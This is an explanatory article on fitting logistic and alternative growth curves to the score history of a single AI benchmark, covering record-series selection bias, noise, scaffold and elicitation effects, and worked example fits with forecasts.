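# Fitting and Extrapolating Logistic Curves to the Score History of a Single AI Benchmark

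## What a benchmark score history is and what a fitted curve assumes

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for marking the answers. Researchers give the tasks to successive AI models, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. On a plot of the best scores against the models' release dates, the points often form an S that is nearly flat at the bottom, climbs steeply, and is nearly flat again at the top. Forecasters fit a mathematical S-curve, most often the logistic curve, to the existing scores and extend it to predict later scores.

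People want such forecasts for different reasons. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, uses them to estimate which kinds of scientific work AI could do by 2030. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods starts from a forecast for RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that take people about eight hours each. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicts scores on RE-Bench and two other benchmarks, one for software repair and one for cybersecurity. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ask how high a score a developer can reach with a given amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train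 a model).

According to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*, the European Commission has discussed a proposal that would require AI providers to estimate when their future systems may exceed the highest tier of systemic risk that any of their existing models has reached. The proposal calls for "structured forecasting methods", and a benchmark trend is an obvious candidate input.

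### Tasks, scores and dates

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has 500 tasks. Each is a real issue, such as a bug report, from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model edits the code to resolve the issue, and it succeeds if the edited code passes unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code behaves correctly. The score is the percentage of issues resolved, so a model that resolves 360 of the 500 scores 72%.

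The benchmark includes only issues with a unit test, and Epoch AI points out that almost all of them are small repairs to one or two files. So a score of 72% does not mean that a model can do 72% of a programmer's job. A curve fitted to these scores forecasts only future scores, so any claim about programmers' work needs a further argument.

A score is also somewhat noisy because it is an average over a limited number of tasks. The textbook estimate of that noise, the standard error, is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. For a score of 72% on 500 tasks, this is about 2 percentage points, so two models whose scores differ by 2 points may well be equally good.

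This matters most at the top of the scale. A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so near the ceiling that it no longer separates models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by testing whether the gap between the best and fifth-best models is larger than the noise. It found saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks. A benchmark's grade depends heavily on how much noise one allows for. By default, the paper replaces n, the number of test questions, with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate. With n itself, only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept the same grade on a five-step scale, although the ranking stayed much the same.

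They also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the leading models have similar scores well below the ceiling. A new kind of model can end a stagnation. This is a problem for forecasters because a flat stretch at 40% can look just like the top of a logistic curve.

A score history is the list of dated scores that successive models have obtained on one benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives two entries: the best score was 72% when a group of forecasters made their predictions for 2025, and 81% at the end of the year. (Some of those forecasters reasoned from the S-curve without fitting anything. They argued that benchmarks tend to saturate quickly once scores reach the "steep part of the s-curve".)

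Real score histories are sparse. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but found scores for only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs. Gaps arise because developers stop running old tests on new models, and new tests did not exist when the old models came out. Forecasters then usually keep only the record series, the scores that beat all earlier ones. In Krakauer's data, this left seven to ten points for each of the five benchmarks to which he fitted curves.

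### The logistic curve

The logistic curve has the formula

y(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

where y(t) is the score at time t. The ceiling, L, is the score that the curve approaches but never passes. The midpoint, t0, is the date at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. The curve rises fastest there, which is why people also call it the inflection point. The steepness, k, sets how quickly the curve climbs: the stretch from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/k years.

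With L = 100%, t0 = 2 years and k = 1.3 per year, the exponential term at year 0 is exp(2.6), or about 13.5, so the score is 100 divided by 14.5, or about 7%. At year 2 the term is 1 and the score is 50%. At year 4 the term is 0.07 and the score is 93%. The score takes 3.4 years to rise from 10% to 90%. The table shows this curve, then the effect of changing one parameter at a time.

| Curve | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
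|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 100%, t0 = 2, k = 1.3 | 7% | 21% | 50% | 79% | 93% | 98% |
| Later midpoint: t0 = 3 | 2% | 7% | 21% | 50% | 79% | 93% |
| Greater steepness: k = 2.6 | 1% | 7% | 50% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| Lower ceiling: L = 80% | 6% | 17% | 40% | 63% | 74% | 78% |

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) presents the logistic curve as the solution of a growth equation in which the rate of increase is k · y · (1 − y/L). While y is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As y nears L, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth slows towards zero with it. In an epidemic, the equation describes a causal process, since infected people infect others until few are left to infect. Benchmark scores have no such mechanism to explain why they should follow the curve, because solving one task does not cause the next to be solved.

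The better reason to expect a logistic curve comes from the tasks. A score is bounded because a model can solve anywhere from none of the tasks to all of them. Between those bounds, scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve because tasks differ in difficulty, and improving models solve the few easy ones first, then the many of medium difficulty, and finally the few hardest. If the difficulties follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, and the models' ability rises at a steady pace, the share of solved tasks follows the logistic curve exactly.

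*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula of this kind to put many benchmarks on one scale. It models a score as σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the standard logistic curve, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is larger when the benchmark's tasks are closer to each other in difficulty. If the capability of the best models rises by g units a year, the steepness of the score history is k = α · g. The steepness therefore depends on both the benchmark and the pace of AI progress, and a single score history is not enough to separate their effects.

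Guessing can raise the lowest expected score above zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores about 25%, so the S-curve starts there. Epoch AI rescales scores so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect result becomes 1. A raw score of 40% on a four-option test becomes (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 20%. On the raw scale, the midpoint of a curve that runs from 25% to 100% is 62.5%. Errors in the benchmark can also keep the curve's ceiling below 100%.

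### Fits, residuals and backtests

Fitting a curve means choosing L, t0 and k so that the curve passes as close as possible to the known scores. A residual is the observed score minus the curve's value at the same date. Suppose a benchmark's best scores at years 0 to 3 were 10%, 19%, 52% and 80%. Against the first row of the table, the residuals are 3, −2, 2 and 1 points. The usual summary is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared residual. Here it is about 2.1 points, or 0.021 when scores run from 0 to 1.

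The pattern of the residuals can be more informative than their size. On SWE-bench Verified, Ho and colleagues found that their formula predicted too low a score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They took this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more heavily for code. In a score history, a run of positive residuals among the latest scores suggests that progress has outpaced the curve.

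Small residuals are weak evidence that a curve will predict future scores well. Extrapolation means reading the curve beyond the last data point, and the forecast horizon is the time between that point and the date being forecast. Sandberg and colleagues stress the difference between forecasting and "backcasting", which means fitting a curve to an existing dataset. A forecaster also fits a curve to existing data, but is missing every future data point rather than a random subset of the data.

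A backtest measures forecast error, which is the error that matters when extrapolating a curve. The forecaster picks a past date, fits the curve only to data from before it, and compares the forecasts with later scores. Zhang and colleagues fitted their S-curves to earlier generations of models and evaluated them on later releases. The RMSE of a fit is averaged over points that helped shape the curve, so a reader who mistakes it for the RMSE of a backtest, which is averaged over forecasts, will usually be too confident in the forecasts.

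### What an extrapolation assumes

Every extrapolation of this kind assumes that the test stays the same, that the drivers of progress continue at the same pace, and that the chosen curve family is the right one for the scores. A close fit to past scores does not establish any of these assumptions.

A benchmark can change over time. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists both an old version 1 and a version 2 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. A series that combined the two could show a jump or dip that had nothing to do with the models. Test conditions can also change while the tasks stay the same. Scores depend on elicitation, the effort put into prompts, tools and extra computation to get the best out of a model, and evaluators do not all make the same effort. Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified series in *AI in 2030* includes scores that developers obtained with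 private methods, though Epoch AI judges that the public results alone would give a similar trend.

The assumption about pace is easy to overlook because the date is the only input to a curve fitted against time. The date stands in for everything that changes with it, including training compute, algorithms, data, and how hard companies work on that particular benchmark. Epoch AI leaves these out of the equation and defends the extrapolation separately, arguing that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and can keep growing at that rate until 2030. It also lists what could break the trend, including a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research.

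The pace of progress may have changed once already. In late 2024, companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to their capability estimates up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. When they searched for a break in the trend, they found one in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the speed-up fell just short of their twofold threshold, and in simulations without any acceleration their method falsely detected one 38% of the time.

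Still, a doubling of pace would matter a great deal to anyone extrapolating one benchmark. In the worked example, if the pace doubled at year 1, when the score is 21%, the score at year 2 would be 79% instead of the 50% given by the old curve.

Fitting a curve also means assuming a curve family. The logistic curve is symmetric, so it approaches its ceiling as gradually as it leaves zero. The Gompertz curve, a common alternative, is asymmetric. It slows down earlier and takes longer to approach its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues see no general reason to suppose that the process behind a set of data is logistic. Scores on a benchmark made up half of school exercises and half of research problems, for example, could well climb twice, with a plateau in between.

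The data seldom determine which curve is right. Krakauer fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line to the series of record scores on five benchmarks, and compared them using the AIC, a statistic that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The logistic curve did best on MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA Diamond (science), and the straight line did best on two mathematics benchmarks. The Gompertz curve did best on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, but its ceiling was 104%, which is an impossible score. On MMLU the AIC values, where lower is better, were 25.9 for the logistic curve, 26.1 for the Gompertz curve and 27.0 for the line. With only seven data points, the AIC could hardly distinguish a curve that levels off at 94% from a line that never levels off.

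## The record series and why it can only rise

The seven MMLU points in Krakauer's comparison form a record series. To build one, a forecaster gives every score a date, usually the model's release date, sorts the scores by date, and keeps only those higher than every earlier score. The table applies this to seven invented models.

| Model | Release date | Score | Best earlier score | In the record series? |
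|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 January | 31% | none | Yes |
| B | 2 March | 28% | 31% | No |
| C | 15 April | 44% | 31% | Yes |
| D | 15 April | 39% | 31% | Depends on the rule |
| E | 20 June | 44% | 44% | Depends on the rule |
| F | 8 August | 41% | 44% | No |
| G | 3 October | 52% | 44% | Yes |

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) keeps a score y from date x unless an earlier date x′ < x has a higher score y′ > y. Model E stays because it equals the record, and model D stays because C, which beat it, came out on the same day. Epoch AI's usual rule is stricter and removes both D and E, because it keeps only the best model of each day, and only if that model beat every earlier one.

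The choice of rule can change the series considerably. Epoch AI lists dated scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. The list has 13 records by reasoning models, from September 2024 to June 2026. The looser rule would keep five more, including OpenAI's o1-preview, which came out on the same day as the slightly better o1-mini. The dates can also change. Epoch AI dated the first release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9 April 2025 in one version of the list and to 31 March in a later one.

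### Records without progress

A record series cannot fall, because a new score changes it only by exceeding the previous best. Luck can therefore raise the series but not lower it, so it rises even when the models are not improving.

Suppose n scores are independent draws from the same distribution. The tenth score is a record if it is the highest of the first ten. Each of the ten is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance is 1/10. By the same argument, the kth score has a 1/k chance of being a record, and the expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. This comes to 2.9 for n = 10 and 5.2 for n = 100. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) explains that the result holds for any continuous distribution and that the sum grows without limit, though only about as fast as the logarithm of n.

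Suppose that developers submit 100 models to a 500-task test, and that each model has a 70% chance of solving any given task. As before, the standard error of each score is about 2 percentage points. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best submission should therefore score about 75%, even though every model's true success rate is 70%.

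| Submissions so far | Expected number of records | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 70.0% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 71.7% |
| 10 | 2.9 | 73.2% |
| 30 | 4.0 | 74.2% |
| 100 | 5.2 | 75.1% |

If the submissions arrive at an even pace, the record climbs 3 points in the first tenth of the period and only 2 more in the rest. On a plot this looks like the top of a logistic curve. A forecaster could easily conclude that scores are approaching a ceiling of about 75%.

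In *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, Møllersen and Holsbø (2023) calculated the same bias for classifiers, models that sort items into categories. For 100 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90% and tested on 3,000 items, the best observed accuracy averaged 91.35%, again about 2.5 standard errors too high. For 1,000 classifiers, it averaged 91.73%.

Real scores vary less from run to run than those in the 500-task example, which assumes a 70% chance of success on every task. Real models solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified by testing three open models in twelve configurations, with ten full runs of each. In one configuration, Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, about half of what the textbook formula gives. Even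 so, its ten runs ranged from 61.8% to 65.0%. Across the twelve configurations, the gap between the best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Most researchers run each task only once, so a new record that beats the old one by 2 points may just be a lucky run.

The bias also depends on how similar the models are. If they tend to succeed and fail on the same items, chance moves their scores together, and the best one stands out less. If some models are plainly worse than others, fewer have a real chance at the record. When Møllersen and Holsbø added both features to their simulation of 1,000 classifiers, the bias fell from 1.7 points to 1.0. The bias is greatest when progress has stalled and many models score close to the record, and it should be smaller still than in the simulation when models are improving fast, because few are then close enough to the record to beat it by luck.

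### Consequences for fitting

The upward bias in the record grows with the number of models competing for it. As a benchmark becomes more popular, its record scores therefore rise faster than the models improve, and the fitted curve is too steep. A constant bias would only shift the curve upwards.

Møllersen and Holsbø propose a correction. They shrink all the observed scores towards a common value, just enough that a simulated contest between models with the shrunken scores would produce the observed best score. In an online contest with 3,558 teams, the winner had an accuracy of 91.16%, and this method estimated the best team's true accuracy at 90.50%. But the correction is incomplete. For the 1,000 identical classifiers with a true accuracy of 90%, it lowered the estimate only from 91.73% to 91.25%. It also requires every competitor's score, and a record series includes only the scores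 that set records.

A record series can also lag behind progress. If a new classifier's true accuracy is 1.1 points higher than that of those 1,000 classifiers, it still has only a 10% chance of reaching their expected best score.

A model enters the record series only if it beats the previous record, so the errors in the series depend on each other. Suppose luck raises one model's score to a record 74%. A later model with a true score of 72% will usually not enter the series, and if it does, its measured score must also have been raised by luck. The usual fitting methods treat the errors as independent, so a forecaster who uses them without accounting for this dependence will be too confident in the fitted curve.

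A record series also discards much of the evidence. In the example of 100 equal submissions, it keeps about five scores and drops the other 95. The average of all 100 scores would normally be within half a point of the true 70%, and together they would show no trend. Epoch AI's two trend lines for the ECI use 23 record models from a list of more than 200. A flat stretch also loses information, because it looks the same whether two models or forty have failed to beat the record.

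Forecasters often support a fit by quoting R², the share of the variation in scores that the fitted curve explains. On a record series, R² is nearly always high because both the points and the curve go up. The five expected scores in the table above come from models that never improve, yet a straight line against the logarithm of the number of submissions fits them with an R² of 0.98. A single random series would be less smooth than these averages. Pimpale and colleagues report R² values above 0.91 for straight lines through frontier models' general capability measures. Those values are high partly because only models on a rising frontier were kept, so the backtests in the same paper are much better evidence for the method.

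### The time since the last record

A record series ends with the latest record, but the time since then is also evidence. How to interpret it depends on whether the models are improving.

Without progress, the gaps between records tend to get longer. After n scores, the chance that the next m scores contain no record is n/(n + m), so after 50 scores, the next 50 have an even chance of containing no record. Wergen notes that the average wait between records is infinite in this case, because very long waits are common enough to dominate the average.

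If progress is steady, the gaps between records do not keep growing, because the share of scores that are records settles at a constant level. Wergen gives a formula for scores that scatter around a rising average according to a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like with a longer upper tail. In the long run, a share 1 − exp(−c) of the scores are records, where c is the average improvement from one submission to the next divided by the distribution's scale parameter. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 5 points and the average improvement is 0.4 points per submission, c is about 0.1 and roughly one submission in ten sets a record. The chance of 20 submissions in a row without a record is then exp(−2), or 14%, and the chance of 40 in a row is 2%. On these assumptions, a run of 40 submissions without a record is a good reason to doubt that progress has continued at the old pace, while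 a run of 20 is unremarkable.

A forecaster should therefore count attempts as well as months, including only attempts by models with a realistic chance of setting a record. The longest gap in Epoch AI's series for reasoning models began when OpenAI's o1 set a record in December 2024. No model beat it for 104 days, although Epoch's list includes 12 new models from that period, several of them small or inexpensive. The next two records came 16 days apart, so the gap was not a plateau.

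### How elicitation enters the series

A record can also rise because someone finds a better way to use an old model. On a coding benchmark, the model works inside a scaffold, which is software that prompts it, runs its commands and shows it the results. Pimpale and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and the model resolved about 33% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. With the best public scaffold, it resolved 62.2%.

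Other results lie between these two. The model scored 38% on the *SWE-Bench Verified Leaderboard*, which a team at Princeton University maintains. Anthropic got 49% with its own fairly minimal scaffold, a record at the time. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab reached 57.4% with CodeMonkeys, which spends more computation on each task. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and not all of these sources specify which one was tested, so part of the spread may come from differences between the versions. Still, the 29-point gap between the lowest and highest results is more than three times the 9 points by which the record rose between the forecasters' predictions for 2025 and the end of that year.

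The relative difference is even greater for an older model. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier set of the same kind of tasks, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with the best one.

Scaffolds matter so much partly because a model may fail a task once and solve it on the next attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts. A scaffold that made five attempts and always recognised a correct one would raise the score by 18.5 percentage points without any change to the model.

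A forecaster who fits a curve against time attributes all gains to the date, including those from better scaffolds and tuning. Uneven tuning also distorts comparisons between models. A new model tested only with a plain scaffold may miss a record that an older model set after months of tuning.

Dating each score by the model's release creates a further problem. If someone builds a scaffold a year later that improves the model's score, the higher score is entered at the original release date. A backtest on the revised series then uses information that no forecaster had at the time.

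Pimpale and colleagues deal with elicitation by making two forecasts. The "low-elicitation" forecast uses only their own runs of 17 models with the simple scaffold, and the "high-elicitation" forecast adds results from public leaderboards. For SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, the low-elicitation forecast was 54% and the high-elicitation forecast was 87%. The forecast dates for reaching 90% were January 2028 and March 2026, respectively. On Cybench, the cybersecurity benchmark, the two forecasts for January 2026 were much closer, at 55% and 66%, which Pimpale and colleagues suggest is because developers had put far less effort into Cybench.

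The low-elicitation series is cleaner, but only the high-elicitation series predicts the public record. Almost every point in the high-elicitation series comes from a different scaffold, and forecasts from it depend on scaffolds continuing to improve as they have so far.

### Other ways to choose the points

A fixed scaffold removes one source of variation. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes runs in which, by default, every model works in the same simple loop with similar tools and the same limit on the amount of text. It also uses the same 484 tasks for each model, whereas developers have left out different ones: OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. (This matters little in practice. Leaving out Epoch AI's 16 excluded tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.)

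But an evaluator that uses the same scaffold for every model may later change it. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. It re-evaluated key models and now shows only the new results by default. The old and new results do not belong in one series, and neither do results from the two versions of FrontierMath. A common scaffold also does not remove the bias from selecting records, because taking the highest score still favors lucky runs.

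Choosing models by name avoids that bias. The forecaster decides in advance to use, for example, every main numbered release from the leading companies, whatever its score. The series then includes both lucky and unlucky scores, so it can fall as well as rise. But it leaves out records set by other developers and by special versions of a model. Companies also choose the names, so what counts as a main release is partly a marketing decision.

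Taking one maximum per date handles models released on the same day. It does little about luck, because the forecaster is still choosing the highest score, and this selection may happen several times. When Epoch AI prepares scores for the ECI, for example, it takes each model's best result on a benchmark across settings such as how long the model may think. A forecaster who then keeps only the best model of the day, and only if it beats all earlier models, has taken a maximum three times.

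Quantile regression uses all the models and fits a curve that should lie above a chosen share of their scores. Zhang and colleagues chose 98% because their data contained many outliers, and they did not want a few of these to determine the curve. Their fit applies a penalty of 0.98 for each point a score is above the curve, but only 0.02 for each point it is below. The total penalty is lowest when about 2% of the scores lie above the curve.

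They fitted an S-curve in this way to scores against the logarithm of training compute, though the date would also work. They then checked what share of the models from the following period fell below the curve. On average, this share differed from 98% by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. On a test of difficult mathematics, too many later models scored above the earliest curve. These checks covered only amounts of compute found in both periods, so they are not evidence that the curve can be extended to larger amounts.

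The method also needs a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues had thousands of models, but in a score history with 40 entries, the top 2% is less than one model, and the curve will again follow the records. If the forecaster fits against the date, the release of many small, weak models would lower the 98% curve even if the best models had not changed.

### Epoch AI's four versions of the data

How much does the choice of points matter for the conclusions? Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives one answer. It examines four measures of AI capability: the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI prepared the data for each measure in four ways:

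- **Records on release:** only models that beat all earlier ones.
- **Named releases:** the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants.
- **Daily maximum:** one value for every day, which is the best score so far.
- **Daily interpolation:** one value for every day, on a straight line between one record and the next.

Interpolation is meant to correct for changes in how often companies release models. If they release one model a year, the record lags behind what they can build for most of the year. Switching to monthly releases shrinks that lag, so a plot of the daily maximum would show a speed-up even if the underlying progress had not changed.

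Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each version and compared their predictions for later data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines described the data best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, the WeirdML index, showed no acceleration. These broad conclusions held for all four versions of the data.

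The agreement is reassuring, but the four versions are not independent. The two daily versions are built from the records on release, so any luck in those records affects them too. Only the named releases are chosen without regard to their scores, which makes them the most useful check. All four versions use the same underlying results, so none of them removes differences in elicitation. The study also tested for a large effect on scales with no upper limit. On a single benchmark with a ceiling, a few lucky points near the top could matter much more.

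## Choosing a curve and estimating it

After deciding which scores to use, a forecaster must choose a curve and a way to fit it. The running example is an invented benchmark of 500 tasks, on which the record scores were 5%, 9%, 15%, 27% and 40% at years 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Depending on the curve, the forecast for year 3 is 54%, 59%, 71% or an impossible 122%. Keeping the logistic curve but changing the fitting method moves the forecast by less than one percentage point.

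### The candidate curves

In these formulas, y is the score, p is the score as a fraction of 1, t is the date, C is training compute, and ln is the natural logarithm. The other letters are parameters that the forecaster estimates or fixes in advance.

| Curve | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Score linear in date | y = a + bt | 2 |
| Score linear in log compute | y = a + b · log₁₀(C) | 2 |
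| Exponential (log score linear in date) | ln(y) = a + bt | 2 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 100% (logit linear in date) | ln(p/(1 − p)) = k(t − t0) | 2 |
| Three-parameter logistic | y = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0))) | 3 |
| Four-parameter logistic | y = c + (L − c) / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0))) | 4 |
| Gompertz | y = L · exp(−exp(−k(t − t0))) | 3 |
| Richards | y = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − τ)))^(1/d) | 4 |

A straight line in date is the simplest curve and is often good enough over short horizons. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), a system for grading benchmarks, fits one by least squares and projects a benchmark's mean score 30 days ahead to estimate how much room for improvement will remain. For the invented series, the line rises 17.6 points a year, so 30 days add 1.4 points. The projection makes up 20% of the index's saturation grade because short-term projections are uncertain.

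A line in log compute adds the same number of points for every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, its base-10 logarithm rises by 0.6 a year, so a gain of 17.6 points a year equals 29 points per tenfold increase. A line in time and a line in log compute give different forecasts only if the growth rate of compute changes, which is a question about the predictor rather than the shape of the curve.

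An exponential curve multiplies the score by the same factor each year. *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 tasks on which AI agents can keep improving their work for many hours, measured how many points successive models gained in their first two hours on 18 of the tasks. It fitted an exponential to those gains by fitting a straight line to their logarithm against release date, and found that the gain doubled about every three months. That cannot continue for long, because the models started at about 7 points out of 100 and so could gain at most 93.

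The logit is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks. If the logit rises in a straight line, the score follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* uses this two-parameter form for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. Ho and colleagues justify their S-curve by assuming that a model's score rises roughly linearly with its capability unless the benchmark is far too hard or far too easy, and then smoothing the two corners where the sloped line meets the flat sections.

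The three-parameter logistic also estimates the ceiling, L. The four-parameter version adds a floor, c, such as the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. Each extra parameter uses up a degree of freedom. Krakauer's logistic and Gompertz curves had four parameters each. Fitting four parameters to the seven MMLU points leaves three degrees of freedom for testing the curve's shape.

The Gompertz and Richards curves do not assume the logistic curve's symmetry. A Gompertz curve rises fastest at L/e, or 37% of its ceiling L, while a logistic curve rises fastest at 50%. *Choosing a growth curve to model the Covid-19 outbreak* (Molina-Cuevas, 2020) shows that a Richards curve rises fastest at L/(1 + d)^(1/d). This is 50% of the ceiling when d = 1, where the curve is logistic, and 58% when d = 2. As d approaches zero, it approaches the Gompertz value of 37%. The Richards curve can therefore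 match either of the others, but only if the data are good enough to estimate d.

### Where the logistic curve resembles the others

Such different curves can all look right because a logistic curve starts out nearly exponential. The score y rises at a rate of k · y · (1 − y/L), and while y is small compared with the ceiling L, the curve is close to the exponential L · exp(k(t − t0)). The exponential is too high by a factor of 1/(1 − y/L), which is an error of 5% when the score is a twentieth of the ceiling, 25% when it is a fifth, and 100% at the midpoint. An exponential that matched the earliest scores perfectly would therefore reach the ceiling when the logistic curve was only halfway there.

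At the midpoint, y = L/2 and the growth rate is k · L/2 · 1/2, or kL/4. With a ceiling of 100% and a steepness of 1.28 per year, this is 32 points a year. A straight line with that slope stays within about 1.2 points of the curve from 30% to 70%. Above that range the line increasingly overshoots, and it is at 105% when the curve reaches 90%.

Near the top, the remaining gap shrinks exponentially. For t well past the midpoint, L − y is roughly L · exp(−k(t − t0)), so the gap halves every ln(2)/k years, or every six and a half months when k = 1.28. In the example below, the gap is 10.3 points at year 4 and 3.1 points at year 5. If the ceiling is known, someone with late data can check for this pattern by plotting the gap on a logarithmic scale and looking for a straight line.

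The best-fitting simple curve depends on which part of the S-curve the score history covers. An exponential fits well when scores have climbed from 2% to 12%, and a straight line fits well when they lie between 30% and 70%. In either case, the underlying curve could still be logistic.

### Five scores and four forecasts

A forecaster can fit each of the four two-parameter curves in the example by transforming the scores and drawing a straight line through the results. The same method works for the Gompertz curve if the forecaster fixes its ceiling at 100%, because −ln(−ln(p)) is then linear in date.

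The least-squares line is the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals. The average date is year 1, so the dates are offset from it by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 years. The slope is the sum of each value times its date's offset, divided by the sum of the squared offsets. For the raw scores, the first sum is −5 − 4.5 + 0 + 13.5 + 40 = 44 and the second is 1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.5, so the slope is 44/2.5 = 17.6 points a year. The line passes through the average score, 19.2%, at year 1, and two years later it reaches 19.2 + 2 × 17.6 = 54.4%.

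The same steps give the other columns:

| | Score (%) | ln(score in %) | Logit | −ln(−ln(p)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 5 | 1.609 | −2.944 | −1.097 |
| Year 0.5 | 9 | 2.197 | −2.314 | −0.879 |
| Year 1 | 15 | 2.708 | −1.735 | −0.640 |
| Year 1.5 | 27 | 3.296 | −0.995 | −0.270 |
| Year 2 | 40 | 3.689 | −0.405 | 0.087 |
| Average | 19.2 | 2.700 | −1.679 | −0.560 |
| Slope per year | 17.6 | 1.052 | 1.279 | 0.596 |
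| Line at year 3 | 54.4 | 4.803 | 0.880 | 0.632 |
| **Forecast for year 3** | **54%** | **122%** | **71%** | **59%** |
| RMSE in points | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The last step is to undo the transformation in each transformed column, which gives exp(4.803) = 122 for the exponential and 1/(1 + exp(−0.880)) = 0.71 for the logistic curve. The logistic curve reaches its midpoint when the logit is zero, at 1 + 1.679/1.279, or year 2.3.

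The fitted logistic curve gives 4.9%, 9.0%, 15.7%, 26.1% and 40.2% at the five dates, all within a point of the scores. A quick check of the steps between neighbouring values also supports the logistic curve. The raw scores rise very unevenly, by 4, 6, 12 and 13 points. Their logarithms rise by 0.59, 0.51, 0.59 and 0.39, so the growth rate falls at the end. Their logits rise by 0.63, 0.58, 0.74 and 0.59, with no obvious trend.

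The exponential passes 100% at year 2.8. Exponentials fitted to real benchmark scores can do this too. *The Shape of the Thing*, an essay by the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, fitted exponentials to percentage scores on four benchmarks. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* examines these charts. One curve was fitted to five scores from GDPval, which compares AI's work with that of human professionals. It was at 87% on 5 March 2026 and doubled every 237 days, so it would have passed 100% about seven weeks later. On GPQA Diamond, the exponential was above the scores of the latest eight models. Such a run of residuals on one side is a sign that the curve has the wrong shape.

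The post is right that an exponential is a poor default for a percentage, but it also mistakenly treats the S-shape of the scores as evidence against exponential improvement in AI. Scores have to level off near 100% even if the models' underlying ability keeps growing at the same pace or faster.

### Three ways to fit the same curve

The table's logistic forecast comes from a regression on logits, which minimises squared residuals on the logit scale. A forecaster can also minimise squared residuals of the raw scores or maximise a binomial likelihood. All three methods fit the same family of curves but weight the points differently.

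*Least squares on raw scores.* The forecaster chooses trial values of k and t0, calculates the curve's five residuals in percentage points, and sums their squares. Software then adjusts k and t0 in small steps until the sum stops falling. The score is not a linear function of the parameters, so no formula gives the best values directly. The search can stop at a poor solution, so it is wise to start it from several places. For the invented series, this gives k = 1.29 and t0 = 2.31, and the forecast is 71%.

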